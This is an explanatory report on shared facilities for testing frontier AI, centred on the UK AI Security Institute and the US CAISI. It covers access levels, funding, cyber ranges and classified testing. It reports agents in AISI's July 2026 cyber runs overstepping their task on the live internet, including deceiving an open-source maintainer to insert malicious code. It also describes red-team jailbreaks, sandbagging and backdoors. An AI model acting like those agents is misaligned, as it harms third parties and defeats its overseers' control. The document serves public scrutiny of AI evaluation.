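# Shared facilities for testing frontier AI: where they are, who staffs them and who may use them

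## What a shared evaluation facility is and what its designers must decide

A shared evaluation facility is a building, team, test range or computing system used to test frontier AI models from more than one developer. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers test these models themselves and increasingly let outsiders such as government institutes, contractors and non-profit research groups test them too. When the same outsiders test the models of rival companies, someone must decide where they work, who pays them and how much of each model they may see.

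In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public, could take over a corporate network on its own. AISI had built a simulated company network named "The Last Ones", on which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

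The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### What such a test needs, and which parts several developers can share

Testers need access to the model and need to run it at length. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

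They also need a safe place to run it. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a network of simulated targets that a model can attack without harming anyone. Isolation matters more as models improve. In another AISI cyber evaluation, the testers gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and discussed it again in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

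A facility also needs experts to build the range, direct the model and judge what it did. AISI has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Their test material has to stay secret, because if the solution to the 32 steps got into a model's training data, a high score might reflect memory rather than skill at attacking networks.

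The last requirement is enough time, which outside testers seldom get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

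A facility can use the same range, isolated computers, staff and secret tasks to test Anthropic's model one week and OpenAI's the next. Each model, however, belongs to one company, which gives the testers some degree of access to it. Specialists' time is also limited, so a week spent on one model delays the testing of another.

Sharing takes four forms:

- Shared premises are a building or secure room to which several developers bring models or send staff.
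- Shared people are one team that tests for several developers, whether in its own offices or as a mobile team that travels to theirs.
- Shared test equipment is a range or a set of tasks on which everybody's models run. AISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through the same 32 steps as the Claude models.
- Shared remote access leaves each model on its developer's servers, and testers in different places reach it over a network.

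Real institutions combine these forms. AISI, for example, has premises, a permanent team and its own ranges, though each could exist without the others.

### Terms for the tests and the models

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined person can make it do. The attack on "The Last Ones" measured what a model could do. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The Indian Express describes four AISI experts testing a chatbot that declined to explain how to make anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

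Testers can mistake a model's safeguards for a lack of ability. A model that refuses to hack will score zero on a cyber range, even though a user who finds a way round the refusal might get a capable attacker. Developers therefore sometimes supply a safeguards-reduced model, a version with its refusals or filters weakened or removed, so that testers can measure the underlying ability. Charnock and colleagues call a version without the training that produces refusals "helpful-only". A safeguards-reduced model would also be useful to a criminal, so any facility that receives one has to guard it.

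Guarding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, is even more important because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or filters. Testers do not need a copy of the weights for most tests, since the developer can run the model and send them the answers.

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release, when the developer can still delay the model or add safeguards. A facility that tests only finished models will miss problems a model causes inside the company that is still building it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

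### Three levels of access

"Access" to a model can mean anything from a chat window to its inner workings, and for a long time evaluators, companies and regulators had no common scale for it. Charnock and colleagues proposed one with three levels, each covering what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
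|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts, outputs and the model's written reasoning; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; filters that testers can switch on and off | Sensitive topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; assertions about internal test results; design and performance of the filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning (further training) on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks each token, the probabilities of those tokens, and the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus settings for tools and data connections, and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
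| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the power to read and change the model's internal states, fine-tuning towards any goal the testers define, and full access to the filters | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days |

AL1 requires more of a developer than the phrase "black-box" suggests. It includes helpful-only versions of the model and a month of working time, so a tester who gets a week with the ordinary product has less than AL1.

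The levels differ in which questions testers can answer. At AL1, testers can find out before release what a model can do without its refusals and filters. Testers with only the public product can't, because its safeguards hide the limit of its ability. A range test such as AISI's needs little beyond AL1, since the testers send instructions and watch what the model does.

At AL2, testers can examine whether someone could retrain the model to do something dangerous that no prompt brings out. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on ability than prompting alone. Token probabilities let testers use fewer runs to estimate how often a model would succeed, which saves some of their limited time.

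AL3 lets testers examine a model's internal activity to check whether a low score is genuine or the model is sandbagging, which means holding back, in a way that neither its answers nor its written reasoning reveals. The evidence for AL3 is thinner than its position at the top of the scale implies, because it comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies today.

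Giving evaluators more in one column of the table does not make up for giving them too little in another. For example, a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for evaluators who have the entire training dataset. Similarly, a team with only four days can make little use of a large file of internal reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar abbreviation for a different scale. It grades audits of whole companies from AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence the findings deserve. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.

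### Four decisions

The designers of a shared facility must decide where to put it, who works there and who pays them, who may use it, and what may leave the building.

In choosing a location, designers mainly decide whether a model's weights will leave the developer. AISI, for example, works from a government building on Parliament Square in London. If a developer sends its weights to a facility like this, the facility must protect them at least as well as the developer does, possibly against the intelligence services of other states. If the weights stay with the developer, testers visit in person or connect over a network. The weights are then safer, but the testers work on machines that the developer controls, and it may be able to watch which tests they run.

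Staffing depends on funding, which varies widely. The British government has put £360 million behind AISI, while its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026, The Indian Express reports. The British figure is a total and the American one covers a single year, so the gap is smaller than it looks. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI and a separate new laboratory, according to TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory £200 million in credits for the use of their models. The terms were not yet public.

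A tester whose budget comes from the company under test has an incentive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Public funding makes a tester dependent on the government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the American centre's current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre had no permanent leader in November 2026. Its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

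A facility has two kinds of user: developers, who bring models, and others, who want the results. AISI tests under voluntary agreements, so it cannot count on either. In September 2026 news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. In October the British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Where several facilities compete, a developer can choose the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent that.

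Findings, test material, the model itself and what the staff know can all leave the facility. Useful findings can be dangerous. An account of how the red team extracted the anthrax recipe would help the next person to try it, and the reporters who watched agreed not to name the model. AISI gives its results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault, and also publishes research. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and in some cases to regulators, with a redacted version for the public. ABC News reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, which leaves outsiders little evidence for judging the centre's work.

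### The case for sharing and the case against

The plainest argument for sharing is cost. Mythos Preview has now cleared both of AISI's cyber ranges, so AISI needs harder ones with active defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues warn in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that such tests are far more complex and expensive to build.

They also depend on the skill of the human defenders, and skilled people are scarce. A shared team spares each developer from recruiting its own and lets specialists in biology, cybersecurity and AI pool their knowledge.

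A shared facility also makes results comparable. Mythos Preview's 22 steps can be compared with Opus 4.6's 16 because both models attacked the same network with the same token budget.

An outside facility is also at least partly independent of the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in many other industries.

Against this stands the risk of theft. A facility that holds the weights of several developers offers a thief several models for one break-in.

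Secrets can also leak between competitors without theft if evaluators who work for several companies unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, separation of duties and limits on what each evaluator sees can probably contain the problem.

Another objection to shared facilities, perhaps a more common one in practice, is that developers may have to queue. If two developers finish models in the same month, either one waits or both get shorter tests, and a company with a release date will be tempted to skip testing.

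Finally, a fault at a shared facility affects everyone who uses it. After the August incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for all developers' models. It did not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October, when tighter internet controls and live monitoring were in place.

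## The UK AI Security Institute: a national team that tests several developers' models

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, an earlier British government team. Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and promised an initial £100 million, according to BusinessCloud. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes its purpose as having technical expertise about AI "in the heart of government". AISI changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports him and his ministers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

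### Offices, staff and money

AISI's main office is in central London, and staff can also work from government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol. In May 2024 the government announced an office in San Francisco. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said it would let AISI hire from the Bay Area and deal directly with the largest AI companies, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. In November 2026 AISI's careers page did not list San Francisco as a work location.

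AISI had just over 30 technical staff when it announced that office, and about 100 employees of all kinds two years later. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, which also reports a government grant of £240 million in 2025. The annual budget is fairer to compare with CAISI's than the £360 million total is. It comes to roughly $88 million, nearly nine times the American centre's $10 million. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 equals almost two years of AISI's budget.

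Technical staff receive a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and AISI pays 28.97% of the base salary into their pensions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that private companies still pay more, though they think AISI has recruited very well regardless. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. AISI offers recruits what most employers cannot, including early access to several companies' models, "ample compute" (it gives no figure) and the freedom to publish. If developers stopped sending models, AISI would therefore find it harder to hire as well as to test.

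For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Security clearance takes longer, because the lower levels usually require two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from a Californian AI company can start on work that needs no clearance, but may wait years to join work that does. Keeping senior people is also a problem. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, who was research director, no longer hold those posts.

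### How a test runs, from agreement to publication

A pre-deployment test starts with a voluntary agreement between AISI and the developer. By October 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models under such agreements, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The developer then gives AISI access to the model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber filters, which block requests for help with hacking, and this control falls within AL1. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" that developers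 gave the British and American institutes in 2025 for work on safeguards. That phrase could cover anything from AL1 to AL3.

It is harder to establish how long AISI gets to test a model. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, but did not include the date it received the model, so outsiders cannot check whether it had the EU code's 20 business days.

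AISI's first published tests, in 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, AISI found. Each challenge tests only one skill, so AISI also runs models on cyber ranges, where they must link dozens of steps across several machines.

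The red team attacks the models' safeguards and has found a way past those of every system it has tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, which summarises AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. However, the time the team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to hours.

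AISI can't require the developer to fix the faults it reports, or make the developer wait for a fix before release.

Some of the results then become public, sometimes quickly. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, ministers wrote to business leaders about the Mythos findings. The letter, *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, cited AISI's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

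AISI does not publish a full list of what it tests. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, found one and kept it private, or never received the model.

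The developer's consent matters at every stage. A company can refuse to send a model, send it too late for thorough testing, leave the filters on, withhold its internal test results, or release the model without fixing the faults AISI found.

### "The Last Ones": one range, many models

AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", and reuses it to test different models. By April 2026, nine models from two rival companies had attacked it. The table shows AISI's results from that month, plus those for the later version of Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

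| Model | Developer | Attempts with up to 100 million tokens | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, later version | Anthropic | 10 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | Anthropic | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 5 each | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 each | 0 |
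| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | none (10 with up to 10 million) | 0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | none (10 with up to 10 million) | 0 |

Once the range exists, testing each new model takes AISI little more than computing and staff time. The range also gives AISI a record that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily have put together alone, since neither is likely to receive the other's unreleased models to test. Governments and the public can use that record to see how quickly the whole industry is moving.

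Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least as wide as 3 successes against 6 would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). The average number of steps is more informative, because a failed attempt that reached step 30 counts for more than one that stopped at step 5. On that measure, the earlier version of Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by six steps. Comparisons with the oldest models are even less exact, because Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had only a tenth of the tokens.

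AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed on it, getting stuck in the ordinary office-computer part before it reached the industrial machinery. The later version completed it. The Decoder reports that AISI's test environment had by then become too easy to measure Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 properly.

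### The runs of 25–28 July 2026

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident that took place while it was comparing a new range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had turned on internet access so that the AI agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber filters.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used deception to pressure its volunteer maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

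Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents went out of bounds in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These percentages are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

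The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them and did not break out of its isolated machines, a point Scientific American also reported. Ordinary customers could not have run the same test, because they do not get these models with the filters off. AISI's special access makes its results informative, but it also made the test environment more dangerous than the products on sale.

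AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

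Besides adding internet controls and live monitoring, AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, where it had been the default in cyber testing. It is also checking that every task has a legitimate solution, and searching the records of past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is to carry out an independent review. Under the new limits, a model that can't download a tool may look less capable than it would be in the hands of a real attacker.

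### Inspect: shared methods without shared premises

Few other evaluators could afford AISI's staff and ranges, but anyone can use Inspect, the software in which AISI writes and runs many of its tests. AISI released it as free, open-source code in spring 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators can run the same test on different companies' models with few changes, and two evaluators in different countries can run it on their own computers and compare results.

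Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 AISI began releasing more of its evaluation software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect to become the industry standard. New testing firms would then spend less on building tools and could hire people who already know the system. AISI would also keep some influence over how others test, even when developers give it no models.

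Evaluators can share the Inspect software and still keep their tasks secret. But it does not give them access to unreleased models or the right to turn off filters, so a university group that runs a hacking test on a public chatbot will partly measure how often the chatbot refuses. Wide use of Inspect also means that an error in its scoring code could distort results at many institutions at once, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

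### Can a tester that relies on goodwill press developers?

Critics have doubted AISI almost from the start. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for legal powers to replace voluntary access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to a similar view in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, said that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

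AISI's publications are evidence against the suspicion that it treats companies leniently to stay on good terms with them. It has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its account of the July incident named two of its most important partners and their models.

They are weaker evidence that AISI can change what a company does. Its best-known result, on Mythos Preview, matched what Anthropic had already said. The company was already holding the model back because of its hacking ability, so AISI did not have to persuade it to delay the release. Developers do fix faults that AISI finds, but a fix that makes a product safer and costs little is easy to agree to. The committee is worried about the harder case, in which AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company wants to go ahead.

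Events in September 2026 showed how easily AISI can lose access to new models. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and on 9 September Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI. Two weeks later, Politico revealed that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from AISI. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that an American official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

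The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports, but AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks when the first report appeared. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said afterwards that a country which relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

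The critics are right that AISI's access is fragile, but a British law might not have secured it in this case, because the obstacle was the American government. If Parliament had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the White House was asking it not to, the company would have had to refuse one of the two governments, and its headquarters and most of its staff and computers are in the United States. The committee itself notes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside the UK's legal reach. Britain could still threaten to block sales of an untested model to British customers. This would give it some leverage, but acting on the threat would deprive British businesses of the model.

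The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had also argued against making AISI the regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. Separation would only partly protect that trust. If AISI's findings could lead a regulator to block a company's product, the company would have a reason to show AISI less than it does now, unless the law also set how much it had to show.

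In October 2026 the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. For now it still relies on persuasion. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation and offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

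## US government testing: CAISI, the NSA and classified premises

The US government splits the testing of frontier models between a small civilian centre and its security agencies. The civilian centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In an order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. The centre's newest name, CAISSI, follows from that order, but most documents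 about the centre still call it CAISI.

Among the security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) matters most. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026, its director has also been responsible for deciding how good at hacking a model must be for the government to ask to see it before release.

### Agreements with five developers

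CAISI depends on developers' consent, as AISI does. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

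By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That number can't be compared with the 30 or more models that AISI had tested by October 2025, because one model may go through several evaluations. Developers also give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and access to these is one of the conditions for AL1. It is unclear whether CAISI can also fine-tune the models, which would bring it closer to AL2, or how many weeks it usually has with them.

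The Congressional Research Service found two gaps in the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. The May 2026 agreements covered more of the frontier developers, but still not Meta.

CAISI can test some models without the developer's permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, so CAISI can run them on its own computers. CAISI found significant security vulnerabilities in the models and published the results, which American companies could use when choosing a model.

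### What CAISI can afford

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million loan spread over two years. Other accounts give $10 million because they leave out the loan.

The Institute for Progress then estimated what CAISI would need to do the work that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for each technical post, or about $350,000 with overheads. The table shows the most technical staff each budget could support at that cost if CAISI spent nothing on computers, contractors or managers.

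| Budget | Amount per year | Most technical posts it could pay for | What CAISI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million | 43 | Part of its assigned work |
| "Limited" | $26 million | 74 | Basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, and baseline standards |
| "Equipped" | $84 million | 240 | All its assigned work, with more tests run more often |

Actual staff numbers would be lower. Even so, the "equipped" budget is close to what Britain already spends on AISI. It includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and following the field. Computing is budgeted at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or roughly $5.7 million. That may be too little if hard cyber tests keep growing, since AISI found that models were still improving after 100 million tokens per attempt.

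The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, almost exactly the "limited" budget. It prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The Institute for Progress suggests that Congress could also create a foundation to let companies and charities support NIST's work. Its proposal would keep CAISI's core work publicly funded and use the foundation for things like fellowships and partnerships. That limit matters because developers who paid for the testers' colleagues would have some of the influence that public funding is meant to prevent.

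### The director who lasted four days

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

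It was reasonable to worry about Burns, because a director who has just left Anthropic might favour former colleagues, and rivals might hesitate to send him their unreleased models. But few people outside the leading developers have worked on frontier models, so a centre that rejects everyone with such ties loses much of the expertise it needs. A long cooling-off period causes a similar loss, because at the pace AISI estimates, cyber capabilities would double three times while a researcher waited a year.

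It is also unclear whether the administration objected to ties with any developer or to Anthropic in particular. Two months earlier the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company, which had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A published rule for all candidates would have made the decision easier to defend. It could have required them to sell their shares in developers and stay out of decisions about a former employer for a fixed time. Under such a rule, Burns could have led CAISI while a deputy handled the tests of Claude.

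CAISI's independence from the White House is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The former officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions, so it is too early to know which effect will be larger.

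### Why nuclear tests need classified premises

The Decoder reports that the May 2026 agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the models "will be tested" there.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a subject that needs classified premises. To find out whether a model could help someone build a bomb, testers have to ask it about the problems that stop most people from building one, and know the right answers. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Even the questions alone could show a foreign weapons programme which problems to work on.

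The model's replies can be secret too, because they may include a correct solution to a weapons problem. Testers therefore need computers approved for classified material, and everyone who reads the results needs a clearance.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test Claude models for nuclear risks. Anthropic does not publish the results. The NNSA gives the company only high-level scores and guidance, to protect nuclear secrets. Anthropic's engineers may therefore learn that Claude has a problem without seeing the reply that revealed it. They can block a wider range of nuclear questions and ask the NNSA to test again, but this may also block harmless questions about reactors or medicine.

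Secrecy also affects where the model runs, because testers can't send classified questions over an ordinary connection to a developer's servers. The developer has to put a copy of the model on a government computer or in a commercial cloud that the government has approved for secret work, and somebody has to guard that copy. One proposal for guarding such copies is CAISI+, a high-security facility that would hold several developers' weights.

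CAISI can draw on other agencies' premises and expertise. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The founding members included the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members lend the taskforce specialists and technical infrastructure, and they attack models in joint red-teaming exercises. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. This is simpler for a developer than making separate agreements with a nuclear laboratory, a cyber agency and a health institute, but it means that much of CAISI's best testing capacity belongs to agencies with other priorities.

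### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a new system for models with advanced hacking ability. They had to consult NIST, among others, but the section does not mention CAISI.

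The system works in four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests that measures a model's cyber capabilities, and set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
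4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still be following the order. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so the government could narrowly meet the EU code's figure of 20 business days if it received the model on the first day and began at once.

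The order also says that the government's access should be subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, precautions against dishonest insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. It leaves the terms to the agencies. The limits on use matter especially because the NSA is a possible customer as well as a tester. The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reported in April that the agency was already using Mythos Preview. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks, so developers may want a promise that models sent for testing will be used only for testing.

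The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

The order is also limited because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered. CAISI and its partners in TRAINS can still test for biological and nuclear risks under their own agreements.

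The order specifies that its third section does not create a compulsory licence or require permission to release a model. Developers can therefore decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in coverage, along with a narrow threshold and a review too short to find the risks.

But declining may be harder than it looks. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 "chaotic". A company that has seen the government restrict a rival's product at short notice has a reason to volunteer for a review, even if no law requires one.

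### A framework the public has not seen

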